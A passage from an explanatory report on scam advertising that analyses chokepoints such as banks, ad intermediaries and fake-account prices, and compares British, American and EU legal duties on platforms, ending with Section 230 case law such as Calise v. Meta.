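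Three banks served the shops behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. The figure is a share of spam rather than sales, because the researchers couldn't see how much each shop sold. They also assumed that all of a program's shops used the same bank, and found only two exceptions among their purchases.

The table also shows why an effective chokepoint must be hard to replace as well as widely used. One registrar handled a large share of the domains, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar. Banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly accept such risky customers. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study, and although many programs changed banks, only one of the banks those programs used hadn't already appeared in the study.

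### What happened when brands complained

A brand can use the same method to get a shop's account closed. Its investigator buys a counterfeit from the shop, and the card network identifies the shop's bank from the payment. The network then tells the bank to deal with the shop or face a fine. Banks commonly hold back about 10 per cent of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, so a shop that loses its account may also lose that money, which in many cases exceeds $1 million.

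Brands began to complain in large numbers in late 2011, after Visa tightened its rules. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 programs selling medicines or software, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a few cases the shop stopped using the payment account within 30 days.

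The table shows what the researchers found when they next ordered from a program after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Result of the next order | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
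| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but medicine sellers were no more likely to disappear after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were about twice as likely to disappear after a complaint, though that figure is based on only 16 accounts. Messages from the sellers support this finding. One program told its marketers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another, and a forum user soon wrote that all the software programs had closed.

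McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one manufacturer pursued every program and then every new account the programs opened, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. But a banking crisis hit one of the Latvian banks the sellers used at about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only reason the campaign worked.

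The surviving sellers adapted because only a brand's owner could complain about a counterfeit. Two programs that sold software dropped the complaining manufacturer's products and kept selling other brands, and some pharmacies switched to unbranded drugs. If only the person or brand shown in an ad were allowed to report it, scammers could exploit the same weakness by using invented doctors.

Other sellers disguised their payments. In 2010 close to 90 per cent of the pharmacies' card payments carried the correct code for medicines. By the end of the study, nearly 70 per cent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

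Some pharmacies tried to keep out undercover buyers by asking new customers for identity documents. This also put off real customers, and one marketer complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were being completed. Screening out undercover buyers can therefore cost a seller much of its income, even when it works.

Payment pressure has had some success against another kind of crime. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) studied services that knock websites offline for a fee and concluded that action against their payment accounts could limit their capabilities.

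### Injected ads and the companies closest to them

In *Ad Injection at Scale* (2015), Thomas, Bursztein and colleagues looked for chokepoints in advertising itself. They studied ad injectors, programs that insert extra ads into the web pages a person visits. Many of the ads were for real shops such as Walmart, which paid for the clicks without knowing that an injector had produced them.

The researchers ran 398 browser extensions that inject ads, opened pages on Google, Amazon and Walmart, and clicked the injected ads at random. They recorded every company that handled each click, which gave them 114,999 chains. Three shopping networks, DealTime, PriceGrabber and BizRate, appeared in 58 per cent of the chains. The study counted clicks in a test, so it doesn't show what share of the money the three networks handled.

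Google's announcement of the study (Thomas 2015, *New Research*) gives the networks' share as 77 per cent. In the paper, 77 per cent is the share of injected ads that came from the three largest injectors, so Google probably confused the two figures.

An advertiser such as Walmart could usually see only the last company that passed on the click. The networks that dealt directly with an injector knew more, because they often gave it its own identifier, which sometimes contained the injector's domain name. They could have cut off the injectors, but they also earned money from the clicks.

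The researchers began to alert the networks and the advertisers. Neither the paper nor Google's later announcements report what the networks did. The study therefore identifies a possible chokepoint but does not show that a warning was enough to close it.

Google acted where it had control. It removed 192 deceptive extensions, with 14 million users, from its Chrome store. The extensions stayed on people's computers at first, and the researchers saw no immediate fall in injected ads. Google's DSP then began to refuse slots that injectors had created. Johnsen (2015) reports in *Cutting unwanted ad injectors out of advertising* that these made up 1.4 per cent of the slots it could buy across all exchanges, and that the share varied widely between exchanges.

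The filter shows that a large DSP can refuse a whole category of bad ad slots without waiting for the exchanges to act. But like Google's ads.txt rule, it protected Google's paying advertisers, whereas a scam-ad filter would turn paying customers away.

### How a check raises the price of a new account

A scammer whose account is banned needs another one. Suppose an account earns the scammer g dollars a day after the cost of the ads, lasts T days before the platform bans it, and costs C dollars to replace. The profit from each account is:

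profit = g × T − C

A check raises the cost of replacing a banned account, and faster detection shortens the time each account lasts. If a scammer makes $100 a day and each account lasts a week, a replacement has to cost more than $700 to make the scam unprofitable. If the platform bans each account after half a day, anything over $50 is enough. A check that is cheap to pass can therefore work if the platform also catches scammers quickly, while an expensive one may fail if accounts last for months.

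Underground market prices show how much a phone check adds to the cost of an account. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts. The study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), show that criminals could pay people $0.70 to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs. Basic Yahoo accounts cost $8 per thousand. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as those without a phone check.

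Sellers then started using free internet phone numbers to pass the check more cheaply, so the price of a phone-verified Google account fell by 30 to 40 per cent, until Google penalised the phone companies whose numbers criminals abused most.

More recent prices come from an index that researchers at Cambridge launched in December 2025. It tracks what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account, and covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

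| Country | Average price per verification | Platform | Average price per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high price of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A country can therefore make fake accounts more expensive without any action by the platforms. But a scammer can often register an account in a country where accounts are cheap and use it in one where they are expensive. This works less well on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the phone number is visible and shows which country the account comes from.

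Some verifications fail, so each verified account costs more than the list price. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. At ten cents an attempt, a verified account would cost about 48 cents from the first seller and 11 cents from the second. Platforms can often recognise the virtual numbers that some sellers use, but numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

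Even $4.93 is far less than a scammer can take from one victim, though these prices are for ordinary accounts, and an account that can run ads may cost more. The agencies that Jeff Horwitz used charged sign-up fees of up to $30. Identity checks should raise the price further. Commsrisk, a trade publication, reports that scammers already pay extra for internet phone accounts that someone else has taken through identity checks. It also describes a proposal for American policy to target the resellers who supply those accounts.

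Sellers also recover quickly from mass bans. Researchers paid about $5,000 for 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, worked out what the accounts had in common, and helped Twitter find millions more. Immediately after the resulting ban, 90 per cent of the new accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery, but this fell to 50 per cent for accounts bought two weeks later.

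A regulator could use these prices to test a new rule. If the price of a verified advertising account triples after a platform introduces an identity check, scammers are probably finding the check hard to pass. But demand also affects prices. In the month before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, although the checks themselves had presumably not changed. The regulator would therefore have to compare the price with those in countries or on platforms that had kept their old rules.

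### Four criteria for a chokepoint

These studies suggest four things to ask about any stage of a scam:

- **Concentration:** How few firms would have to act?
- **Cost of replacement:** How much time and money does a scammer lose when one of them refuses?
- **Ability to see the abuse:** Could the firm recognise the scam with a reasonable check?
- **Reason to act:** Does the firm lose anything if it does nothing?

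The spammers' banks met the first two conditions but did little until the card networks threatened them with fines. The shopping networks were concentrated and could see where the clicks came from, but they had a financial reason to continue.

The next table applies the criteria to a scam ad. The entries are judgements, and conditions vary between countries and companies.

| Stage | Concentration | Cost of replacement | Ability to see the abuse | Reason to act |
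|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad account | High on large platforms | Low with contact checks; higher if the advertiser needs a licence | Good: the platform sees the ad, the account and complaints | Weak without fines |
| Advertiser's payment to the platform | High for cards; lower if an agency takes cryptocurrency | Moderate: another card, perhaps in another name | The platform can spot one card on many accounts; the card network sees only a purchase of advertising | Weak unless the card is stolen |
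| Reseller | High at the top in China, where Meta uses 11 agencies; low among the thousands below them | Low for the advertiser; high for a top agency that loses its status | Good for the agency that deals with the advertiser | Weak unless the platform cuts its commission |
| DSP | Moderate | Low while DSPs share no record of buyers | Good if it checks the ad and the link | Weak unless exchanges refuse its bids |
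| Domain | Low: many registrars | Very low | Poor: the registrar sees a name, not the ad | Weak |
| Messaging app | High: a few large apps | Low: about $1 for a WhatsApp verification | Poor if messages are encrypted; better when users report them | Mixed: scams annoy users, but the app doesn't bear the loss |
| Victim's bank or crypto exchange | Moderate | High for the victim's own bank; lower for the account that receives the money | Partial: it sees the payment but not the ad | Strong where banks must refund victims |

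No stage meets all four criteria, though the ad account comes close on large platforms. Regulators can make accounts harder to replace by requiring stricter checks, and can give platforms a reason to act by fining those that don't carry out the checks.

The top Chinese resellers look like a better target than the domain or the messaging app, because a reseller can't easily replace its partnership with Meta. If Meta dropped the worst resellers, as Rob Leathern suggested, it would put pressure on the rest, much as Visa put pressure on the banks by threatening fines.

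A platform can use a payment card to identify a banned scammer who returns under a new name, but not one who rents accounts from an agency, because the platform then sees only the agency's payment. Platforms could require agencies to record who pays them, and refuse to work with agencies that accept anonymous payments.

### Why payments are a weaker chokepoint for investment scams

The shops in the spam studies took credit cards. A shop's bank was responsible for refunds if customers disputed a payment, so the bank had a reason to investigate. A large online pharmacy that McCoy and colleagues mention got more than 95 per cent of its revenue through card networks. Fake shops and sellers of useless health products still tend to need card payments, so the older results probably apply to them.

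Investment scammers can ask for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency instead of a card payment. A transfer may go to an account that someone has lent or sold to the scammers, who can spread payments over many such accounts at different banks. A cryptocurrency payment can go directly to a wallet that no bank controls. With either method, scammers don't have to persuade a card network's member bank to accept a risky business, and they don't have to leave a deposit that the bank can keep.

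The victims also behave differently from the pharmacies' customers. Some pharmacies that lost their card accounts offered Western Union or electronic cheques, and some software sellers tried Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that the software sellers had little success, and think the success of such methods depends on how familiar customers are with them and how easily they can buy elsewhere. An investment victim often has a friendly "adviser" on the phone who can explain how to open a crypto account and what to tell the bank, so a payment method awkward enough to lose a pharmacy its customer may only delay a scammer.

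Most of the pharmacies and software shops also delivered something. Levchenko and colleagues received goods from 49 of the 56 orders they paid for. According to McCoy and colleagues, repeat orders could make up 30 per cent of a pharmacy's sales. These businesses needed a reliable bank for months, while an investment scammer can abandon a bank account after a few large payments.

Delay also makes investment scams harder to trace. A spam shop took the money minutes after the click, so an investigator could connect the email, the website and the bank with one purchase. Someone who clicks on an investment ad may pay weeks later, after many phone calls. By then the scammer may have deleted the ad and closed the website, and the bank sees only a customer who wants to move their own money. The victim may also have made several payments through different companies.

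Some of the chokepoint remains, because a victim who has never owned cryptocurrency usually has to buy it, often from an exchange and with money from a bank account. The bank and the exchange can hold a first large payment and ask what it is for. Investigators can also pose as victims, as Levchenko and colleagues posed as customers, and ask where to send a deposit. They can then report the account number or wallet address without having paid anything. It is unknown whether this would disrupt investment scams as much as it disrupted software sales, because a new wallet costs almost nothing to create.

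### Sharing signals between firms

Each firm sees a different part of the scam. The platform has the ad and the advertiser's account, the messaging app has the phone number, and the bank knows where the money went. If they shared this information, the platform could use a bank's report about one victim to find the ad, and could warn other platforms by sharing a banned advertiser's details.

Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation launched the Global Signal Exchange in 2024 to let companies pool signs of fraud, such as the addresses of scam websites, on a large scale. Its backers have mostly publicised the number of signals in the system. That number is evidence that companies are taking part, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the exchange prevents. One scam can produce thousands of addresses, and many may be out of use before another company checks them.

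Meta said in October 2024 that about 100 reports from Australian banks had led it to remove roughly 8,000 AI-made celebrity scam ads and about 9,000 pages. That is about 80 ads per report, which suggests that Meta used the reports to find whole networks instead of single ads. It also suggests that Meta's own systems had missed many ads that it could find once it had a lead. Meta didn't say how many of the ads it would have caught anyway or how quickly the scammers replaced them.

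A signal is more useful the longer it stays valid. The malicious domains in Li and colleagues' crawl were in use for about three days on average. If a victim pays two weeks after clicking and tells the bank a week later, the domain will probably be out of use. The payment card used to buy the ads, the phone number or the account that received the money may still be in use, and would be harder for the scammer to replace. Firms should therefore share these details as well as web addresses, although they are more sensitive because some belong to innocent people whose accounts criminals have stolen.

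Sharing scam reports also spreads mistakes. If one platform wrongly reports an honest shop as a scam and five others block it automatically, the shop could lose nearly all its advertising in a day. Platforms can limit this damage by pausing campaigns instead of banning advertisers, and by telling each other when a report turns out to be wrong.

A platform could measure how much signal sharing helps by counting the scam ads it found only because of another firm's signal, and the people who had already seen them. It could also record how long each banned advertiser took to return. Neither Google nor Meta seems to have published such figures.

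## Legal duties to prevent scam ads

Large platforms are well placed to stop scam ads, but they have little reason to try unless they risk being fined. Britain has drafted the most detailed rules on what platforms must do, though none applies yet. The EU's broader duties are already in force. In the United States, the federal rule on impersonation targets scammers, and regulators are considering whether to extend it to platforms.

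### The British duties and when they start

The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on companies that run the largest social networks and similar sites (Category 1 services) or the largest search engines (Category 2A services). They must use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent ads, limit how long such ads stay up, and remove them quickly once the company knows about them. An ad is fraudulent under the Act if someone paid to place it and it amounts to one of several offences, such as fraud by false representation.

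Because the British duty concerns a platform's systems, a platform doesn't break the law each time a deepfake gets through. But it could remove the David Attenborough ad within an hour and still be in breach if it had no sensible way to catch the next one. Taiwan, by contrast, can fine a platform for a single ad.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, 10 per cent of 2024 revenue is about $16 billion, roughly what the company projected earning that year from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's staff had expected fines of up to $1 billion. Ofcom is unlikely to impose the maximum, but a company can no longer assume that a fine will be smaller than its revenue from the ads.

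The duties start only when Ofcom's first code of practice on them comes into force. Ofcom published its draft in July 2026 and closed the consultation on 2 October. It plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, after which the code must go before Parliament. A proposal on software that detects scam ads was due separately in autumn 2026.

A platform that follows the finished code will have a "safe harbour", meaning that Ofcom must treat it as complying with the Act. Platforms can use other methods, but would then have to show that they work. Ofcom accepts that its proposed measures could be expensive, and notes that no major platform already takes all of them.

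### From suspicion to extra checks

The draft begins with a "fraud indicator assessment", in which each platform would work out, at least once a year, which characteristics of ads and advertising accounts indicate a material risk of fraud on its service. Ofcom wants platforms to consider the content of the ads, the details of the accounts, how the accounts behave, whom they target, and which features of the service they use.

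Sometimes one characteristic is enough to suggest a scam, such as an account opened on a device that a banned fraudster had used. Others mean little on their own. An ad with a famous brand's logo, for example, is usually genuine, but it is suspicious if the account is linked to a disreputable domain.

Platforms would base the assessment on at least 12 months of evidence, including complaints, past incidents and the results of their own reviews. They would also ask outside experts and advertising intermediaries for information. Between assessments they would watch for new warning signs, because a list updated only once a year would soon be out of date.

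A platform could judge ads against its own rules, which Ofcom calls using a proxy, without having to decide whether each ad is a crime. For example, a platform that bans ads promising guaranteed returns could look for the characteristics of ads that break that rule.

Meta already scores advertisers for their risk of fraud, so the assessment alone might change little there. The more important change is that Ofcom would expect a platform to examine likely fraudsters more closely, whereas Meta charged them more and let them keep advertising.

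Ofcom leaves platforms to choose how they analyse the evidence, so a reluctant platform might identify very few indicators. But it would have to give the assessment to its most senior governance body, usually the board, and keep it for at least three years. If scam ads later spread, Ofcom could compare what the platform knew with the action it took.

The board would also oversee compliance with all the fraud duties. Directors who received a yearly account of fraud on their service would find it hard to blame middle managers for a limit on lost revenue like the one in Meta's documents.

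### Bans, reports and AI tools

Platforms would have to review ads they have reason to suspect, ban advertisers that post fraudulent ones, and keep those advertisers from returning. A ban is hardest to enforce against scammers who rent accounts, because they can rent another from the same agency.

Expert organisations would get a dedicated channel for reporting fraudulent ads and an ad library with the functions they need to find them. Ofcom aims to get these ads taken down, and a searchable library should help, although Meta's clean-up in Japan showed that a library can be a poor measure of how many scam ads there are.

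The draft also covers the AI tools that platforms give advertisers for making ads. Platforms would test these tools for weaknesses that a scammer could exploit, then deal with any they find. A tester could repeat what happened to Jeff Horwitz by entering an ad that promises 10 per cent a week and checking whether the tool offers more persuasive versions. Such tests can't prevent a scammer from uploading a deepfake made with other software.

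### When a service doesn't control its ads

Most of the draft code is written for services that can see their ads and know who bought them. Ofcom adds a separate rule for services that fill ad slots through the open-display chain. If such a service can't carry out a measure because it lacks control over how ads are placed, it must use "all reasonable endeavours" to achieve something as similar as possible, which usually means getting its intermediaries to do the check.

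Without this rule, a service that lacked control could rely on the safe harbour without doing anything to protect its users. Ofcom interprets "all reasonable endeavours" as every reasonable step within the service's power. The service doesn't have to do anything commercially or financially unreasonable, but a step can be reasonable even if it reduces revenue. The loss of some bids would therefore be a weak reason for not dropping an SSP that refuses to check ads.

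The service must record which measure it couldn't carry out, why it couldn't, what it did instead, and what the result was. The explanation must include technical details of who controls each part of the system.

These records matter because Ofcom has not defined "sufficient control" and expects what counts to vary with the circumstances. A service might exaggerate its lack of control to claim the exception. Ofcom limits this by ruling out the exception for ads that come through a service's own chain, even if other ads on the service come through intermediaries. A service that could review ads itself but hires a contractor to do it also remains fully responsible for the result.

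### Ofcom's two examples, step by step

Ofcom's first example concerns a reported ad. If a social network sells some of its ad slots through an SSP and a user reports the Attenborough deepfake in one of them, the network may not be able to see the ad.

1. The network passes the report to the SSP, whose contract requires it to review suspected ads against the network's advertising policy.
2. The SSP examines the ad and concludes that it is fraudulent.
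3. The SSP or the network blocks the ad so that it can't appear on the network again.

The SSP can stop this ad, but the advertiser's account is at a DSP, which can send a new version of the video with a different link. To stop the advertiser, the SSP also has to either refuse the DSP's bids or get the DSP to close the account.

Ofcom suggests two stronger arrangements. The network could insist on being able to see every ad placed on its service, or the supply-side platform (SSP) could withhold a winning bid from the publisher ad server unless the ad meets the network's conditions. The second arrangement could block a scam ad before anyone sees it, but only if the SSP can recognise the scam.

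The other example concerns account checks, which establish whether an advertiser works for the person or organisation it advertises. The network usually can't find this out, because the advertiser registered with an agency, an advertiser ad server or a DSP.

1. The network requires its SSP to accept ads only from advertisers that someone has checked.
2. The SSP doesn't deal with the advertiser either, so it requires each DSP to carry out the check.
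3. If the advertiser came through an agency, the DSP has to find out who the agency's client is.
4. The network sets performance targets and has the process audited regularly.

The requirement has to pass through two or three contracts before it reaches anyone who knows the advertiser. The SSP would also need a way to tell which bids come from checked advertisers. The DemandChain object, which lists the companies behind a bid, could help if intermediaries adopted it.

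### Where the rule is weak

The Act binds the service at the publisher's end of the chain, but the companies best able to identify the advertiser are at the buyer's end. If a DSP skips a check it agreed to carry out, Ofcom can't fine the DSP for breaking the code. Ofcom can examine whether the service chose its partners sensibly and acted when the check failed. If the service did everything it reasonably could, nobody is fined under the code, even though the DSP could easily have refused the scammer.

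Scammers can also look for the most careless DSP. Suppose an SSP takes bids from 20 DSPs, and 19 of them stop 90 per cent of scam ads while the other stops none. If scammers spread their ads evenly, about 15 per cent get through. Once they discover which DSP doesn't check, they can send all their ads through it, and none are stopped. An audit that finds 95 per cent of DSPs complying would therefore be a poor measure of how safe users are. The SSP has to be willing to drop the DSP that doesn't comply.

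Resale makes this harder, because the contracts would have to cover every company that might resell the slot.

Ofcom defends the rule by saying it expects services to rely on it only in limited circumstances, because most of the largest ones use their own ad chains, which the rest of the code covers. It also argues that the rule reduces displacement, because scammers could move to large services that use outside intermediaries if only platforms with their own chains had to check ads.

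Both points are persuasive for the services the Act covers, but less so for ordinary news sites, which are neither Category 1 nor Category 2A services. Many of the scam ads that Which? found in the open chain were on news pages, where none of these duties would apply.

Ofcom acknowledges that it can't prevent all displacement, but hopes that intermediaries will have a reason to turn away bad advertisers everywhere. A DSP that checked all customers when they opened an account would protect newspapers as well. But it could instead check only the customers whose ads go to services covered by the Act, and keep selling newspaper slots to the rest. Newspapers might then receive more scam ads than before.

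Ofcom says that relatively few intermediaries, mostly big companies, serve the largest services. If several big services demanded the same check, those intermediaries might find it easier to apply it to all their customers. However, a powerful intermediary could respond by charging higher fees.

Ofcom also cites voluntary schemes, such as the ASA's pilot, as evidence that intermediaries are able and willing to help, but the companies that volunteer are probably more cooperative than the DSPs a scammer would look for.

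### The American rule on impersonation

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* has been in force since 1 April 2024. It allows the commission, the country's main consumer protection agency, to seek civil penalties of more than $53,000 per violation from anyone who impersonates a government body, a business, or one of their officials or agents.

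The rule fits the ad in which Donald Trump appeared to promise every American $5,000, because that ad impersonated a government official. It fits less well when a naturalist seems to recommend a crypto platform, since the naturalist is not obviously an official or an agent of any business. Fake celebrity endorsements can still break other American rules against deceptive advertising.

The FTC originally proposed to cover some of the scammers' suppliers too, by banning anyone from providing the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation. It gave the example of a person who makes fake badges for tax agents. It dropped this part after some commenters objected that it could apply too broadly, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*. The objection has some merit in advertising, because an ad slot can carry honest ads as well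 as scams, whereas a fake badge has hardly any honest use. An ad supplier's responsibility therefore has to depend on what it knew.

In March 2024 the FTC proposed a version that took suppliers' knowledge into account. Justia's *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024* (2024) describes a plan to add the impersonation of individuals, which would have covered Attenborough, and to extend liability to suppliers of goods and services who knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their product for impersonation. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* explains that these suppliers could have included generative AI companies and payment processors, but that it was hard to predict how the FTC would interpret "reason to know".

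The phrase could have mattered a great deal for a platform like Meta, which charged suspected fraudsters more for ads. But according to the campaign group Truth in Advertising, the rule still targeted only the scammers as of December 2026.

### The FTC's notice on ad platforms

On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering updating the rule to address the role of platforms. In the notice it published a week later, it asked whether search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces should face rules of their own. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* reports that the notice concentrates on ad-optimisation tools, which platforms use to decide who sees an ad and which version works best.

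MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's complaint that platforms profit from optimising ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". This goes further than accusing platforms of failing to remove an ad. If a few people click on an ad for a fake investment, the platform's software can learn to show it to others who are likely to click, and the platform earns money from finding those victims.

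After this notice, the FTC would still have to propose a specific rule and take comments on it. The existing rule took about 27 months from the first notice to taking effect. At the same pace, a rule for platforms would take effect in early 2029.

Supporters and opponents filed comments at the end of November. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* describes a Google search for "passport application". The top sponsored result was Gov+, a private company whose name, in the group's view, suggests a government connection it doesn't have. The State Department had also paid for an ad, but its website appeared further down.

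Google labels some private passport services "Not a government website", automatically according to its policy. The Gov+ ad had no label. Gov+ often told customers who complained that it doesn't control how search engines display or label its results. Each company could therefore blame the other's actions.

Truth in Advertising also found that 120 of the 141 active passport couriers registered with the State Department used deceptive marketing. A platform that checked only whether a courier was registered would have accepted all 120, so a rule would have to cover what the ads claim as well as who placed them.

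The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made more specific recommendations, saying that platforms should verify who is buying their ad-optimisation services, refuse to sell them to confirmed impersonators, tell consumers about advertisers, and keep records of the ads they sell. The ban on selling to confirmed impersonators would do little by itself, because a scammer using a new account would not yet be a confirmed impersonator. Verification and records would make the ban more useful by helping platforms recognise returning scammers.

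### The dispute over Section 230

The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally bars American courts from treating a website as the publisher of content someone else provided. According to TechFreedom's *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230*, the FTC argues that the law protects only "passive" hosting. On that view, a platform that recommends or promotes a scam ad is responsible for doing so, even though the scammer made the ad.

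TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes the proposal, replies that choosing and recommending content has always been part of publishing. It points out that Section 230 explicitly covers activities such as filtering and organising content, and that all but one of the appeals courts to consider the question have rejected the FTC's view. The exception is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), where the court reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own speech, as the Supreme Court had recently suggested, Section 230 doesn't protect them.

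The think tank also cites *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), in which the Supreme Court declined to adopt a similar theory. This support is weaker than it sounds because the court resolved the case without deciding what Section 230 covers.

TechFreedom warns that even the biggest platforms would go out of business if people could sue them over recommendations. This is a serious argument against reinterpreting Section 230 for all content, since social networks recommend billions of ordinary posts, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only paid ads. A platform has a contract with each advertiser and takes its money, so it can check advertisers without checking every user. However, if courts accepted the FTC's legal theory, it might not be limited to ads.

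EPIC's proposals might avoid some of this problem. A duty to find out who is buying a service concerns the sale, so a platform could comply without judging anyone's content. Platforms would probably still argue that any penalty for selling to a scammer punishes them for publishing the scammer's ad. Targeted News Service reports that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has urged the FTC to reject liability for other people's scams altogether.

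Congress could settle the question by passing a law such as the Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct (SCAM) Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno. The bill would require platforms to verify advertisers and take reasonable steps against fraudulent ads. The FTC and the states would enforce it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

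### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, a company that hosts other people's content isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it knows. Governments can't require the company to monitor everything it hosts, but it must give people a way to report illegal content, including scam ads, and deal with the reports.

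Online platforms must also show next to each ad on whose behalf it is running, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons the user is seeing it. The DSA doesn't expressly require them to verify these names, so they may display the name of a company that a scammer invented. Online marketplaces must collect and check information about the traders that sell through them, but that duty doesn't cover everyone who buys an ad.

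The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the serious risks they create, including through their advertising systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The steps could include verifying advertisers, though the law at first lets each service choose its measures. The services must also keep the public ad libraries that researchers use.

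The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta that covered deceptive advertising, among other subjects. In September 2025 it asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they deal with financial scams. On 3 December 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts posting scam ads. This step was more serious because it can lead to a fine, which could reach about $10 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta can still respond to the evidence or offer changes before the Commission decides.

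The DSA has only a limited effect on the open-display chain. A company that stores ads for its customers may count as a host and have to act on reports, but the duties to label ads and reduce risks apply to platforms. For advertising intermediaries, the law mostly encourages voluntary codes of conduct. A newspaper with a comments section generally isn't a platform either, because the comments are a minor part of its service.

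### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound | What they must check | Open-display firms covered? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act and draft code | Duties start with the final code; decisions due by mid-2027 | The largest social networks and search engines | Whom advertisers act for, signs of fraud, suspected ads | Only through contracts with those services | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
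| US impersonation rule | In force | People and firms that impersonate a government body or business | Nothing; they must not impersonate | Only if they do the impersonating | More than $53,000 per violation |
| FTC notice on platforms | Early stage | Possibly search engines, social networks and marketplaces | Undecided | Undecided | Probably the same as for the existing rule |
| SCAM Act | Bill | Platforms that carry ads | Advertisers' identity, signs of fraud | Not the bill's main target | Penalties sought by the FTC or the states |
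| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Hosts and platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Reports of illegal ads; risks from the ad system | Partly, as hosts; otherwise by voluntary codes | 6% of worldwide revenue |

If the Attenborough deepfake appears on Facebook, Meta already has to act on a report in the EU, and the Commission can investigate whether Meta's systems were good enough. In Britain, Ofcom will be able to investigate this too once the code is in force, and it can compare Meta's practice against a detailed list of measures. In the United States, the FTC can pursue the scammers if it can find them.

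If the same ad reaches a newspaper's website through a DSP and an SSP, none of these regimes clearly requires anyone to check the advertiser before the ad runs. A European host might have to remove the ad once someone reports it, but the DSP that opened the advertiser's account would have no specific duty to ask whether Attenborough had agreed to appear.

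## Court rulings and laws on who bears the losses

When a regulator fines a platform, the government receives the money, and the people who lost their savings may get nothing. They could sue the scammers, but scammers are usually abroad and use false names. Some American victims have sued Meta instead, and most of their cases depend on Section 230, which limits a website's liability for other people's content.

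### How Section 230 works

American law traditionally distinguishes publishers from distributors. A publisher can be liable for anything it prints, but a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was unlawful. In 1995 a New York court treated the internet company Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libellous post because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. Prodigy would have been safer removing nothing, so Congress passed Section 230 the next year to let companies moderate content without taking on this risk.

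In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out three conditions for protection. The company must run an online service, the claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of content, and someone else must have provided that content.

Victims of scam ads therefore have two main ways around the law. They can argue that Meta broke a duty that doesn't come from publishing, such as a duty to keep a promise, or that Meta helped create the ad.

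### Calise v. Meta and the platform's promises

Christopher Calise paid about $49 for a car-engine kit that he saw advertised on Facebook and never received. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy that looked nothing like the one in the ad. In 2021 they sued Meta, alleging that it courted Chinese advertisers it knew were likely to break its rules.

In June 2024, the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment because those claims treated Meta as the publisher of the ads. It let the contract claims continue. The court relied on an earlier case in which Yahoo had promised a woman that it would remove fake profiles with nude photos of her, but didn't. Although removing content is something publishers do, Yahoo's duty to remove the profiles came from its promise.

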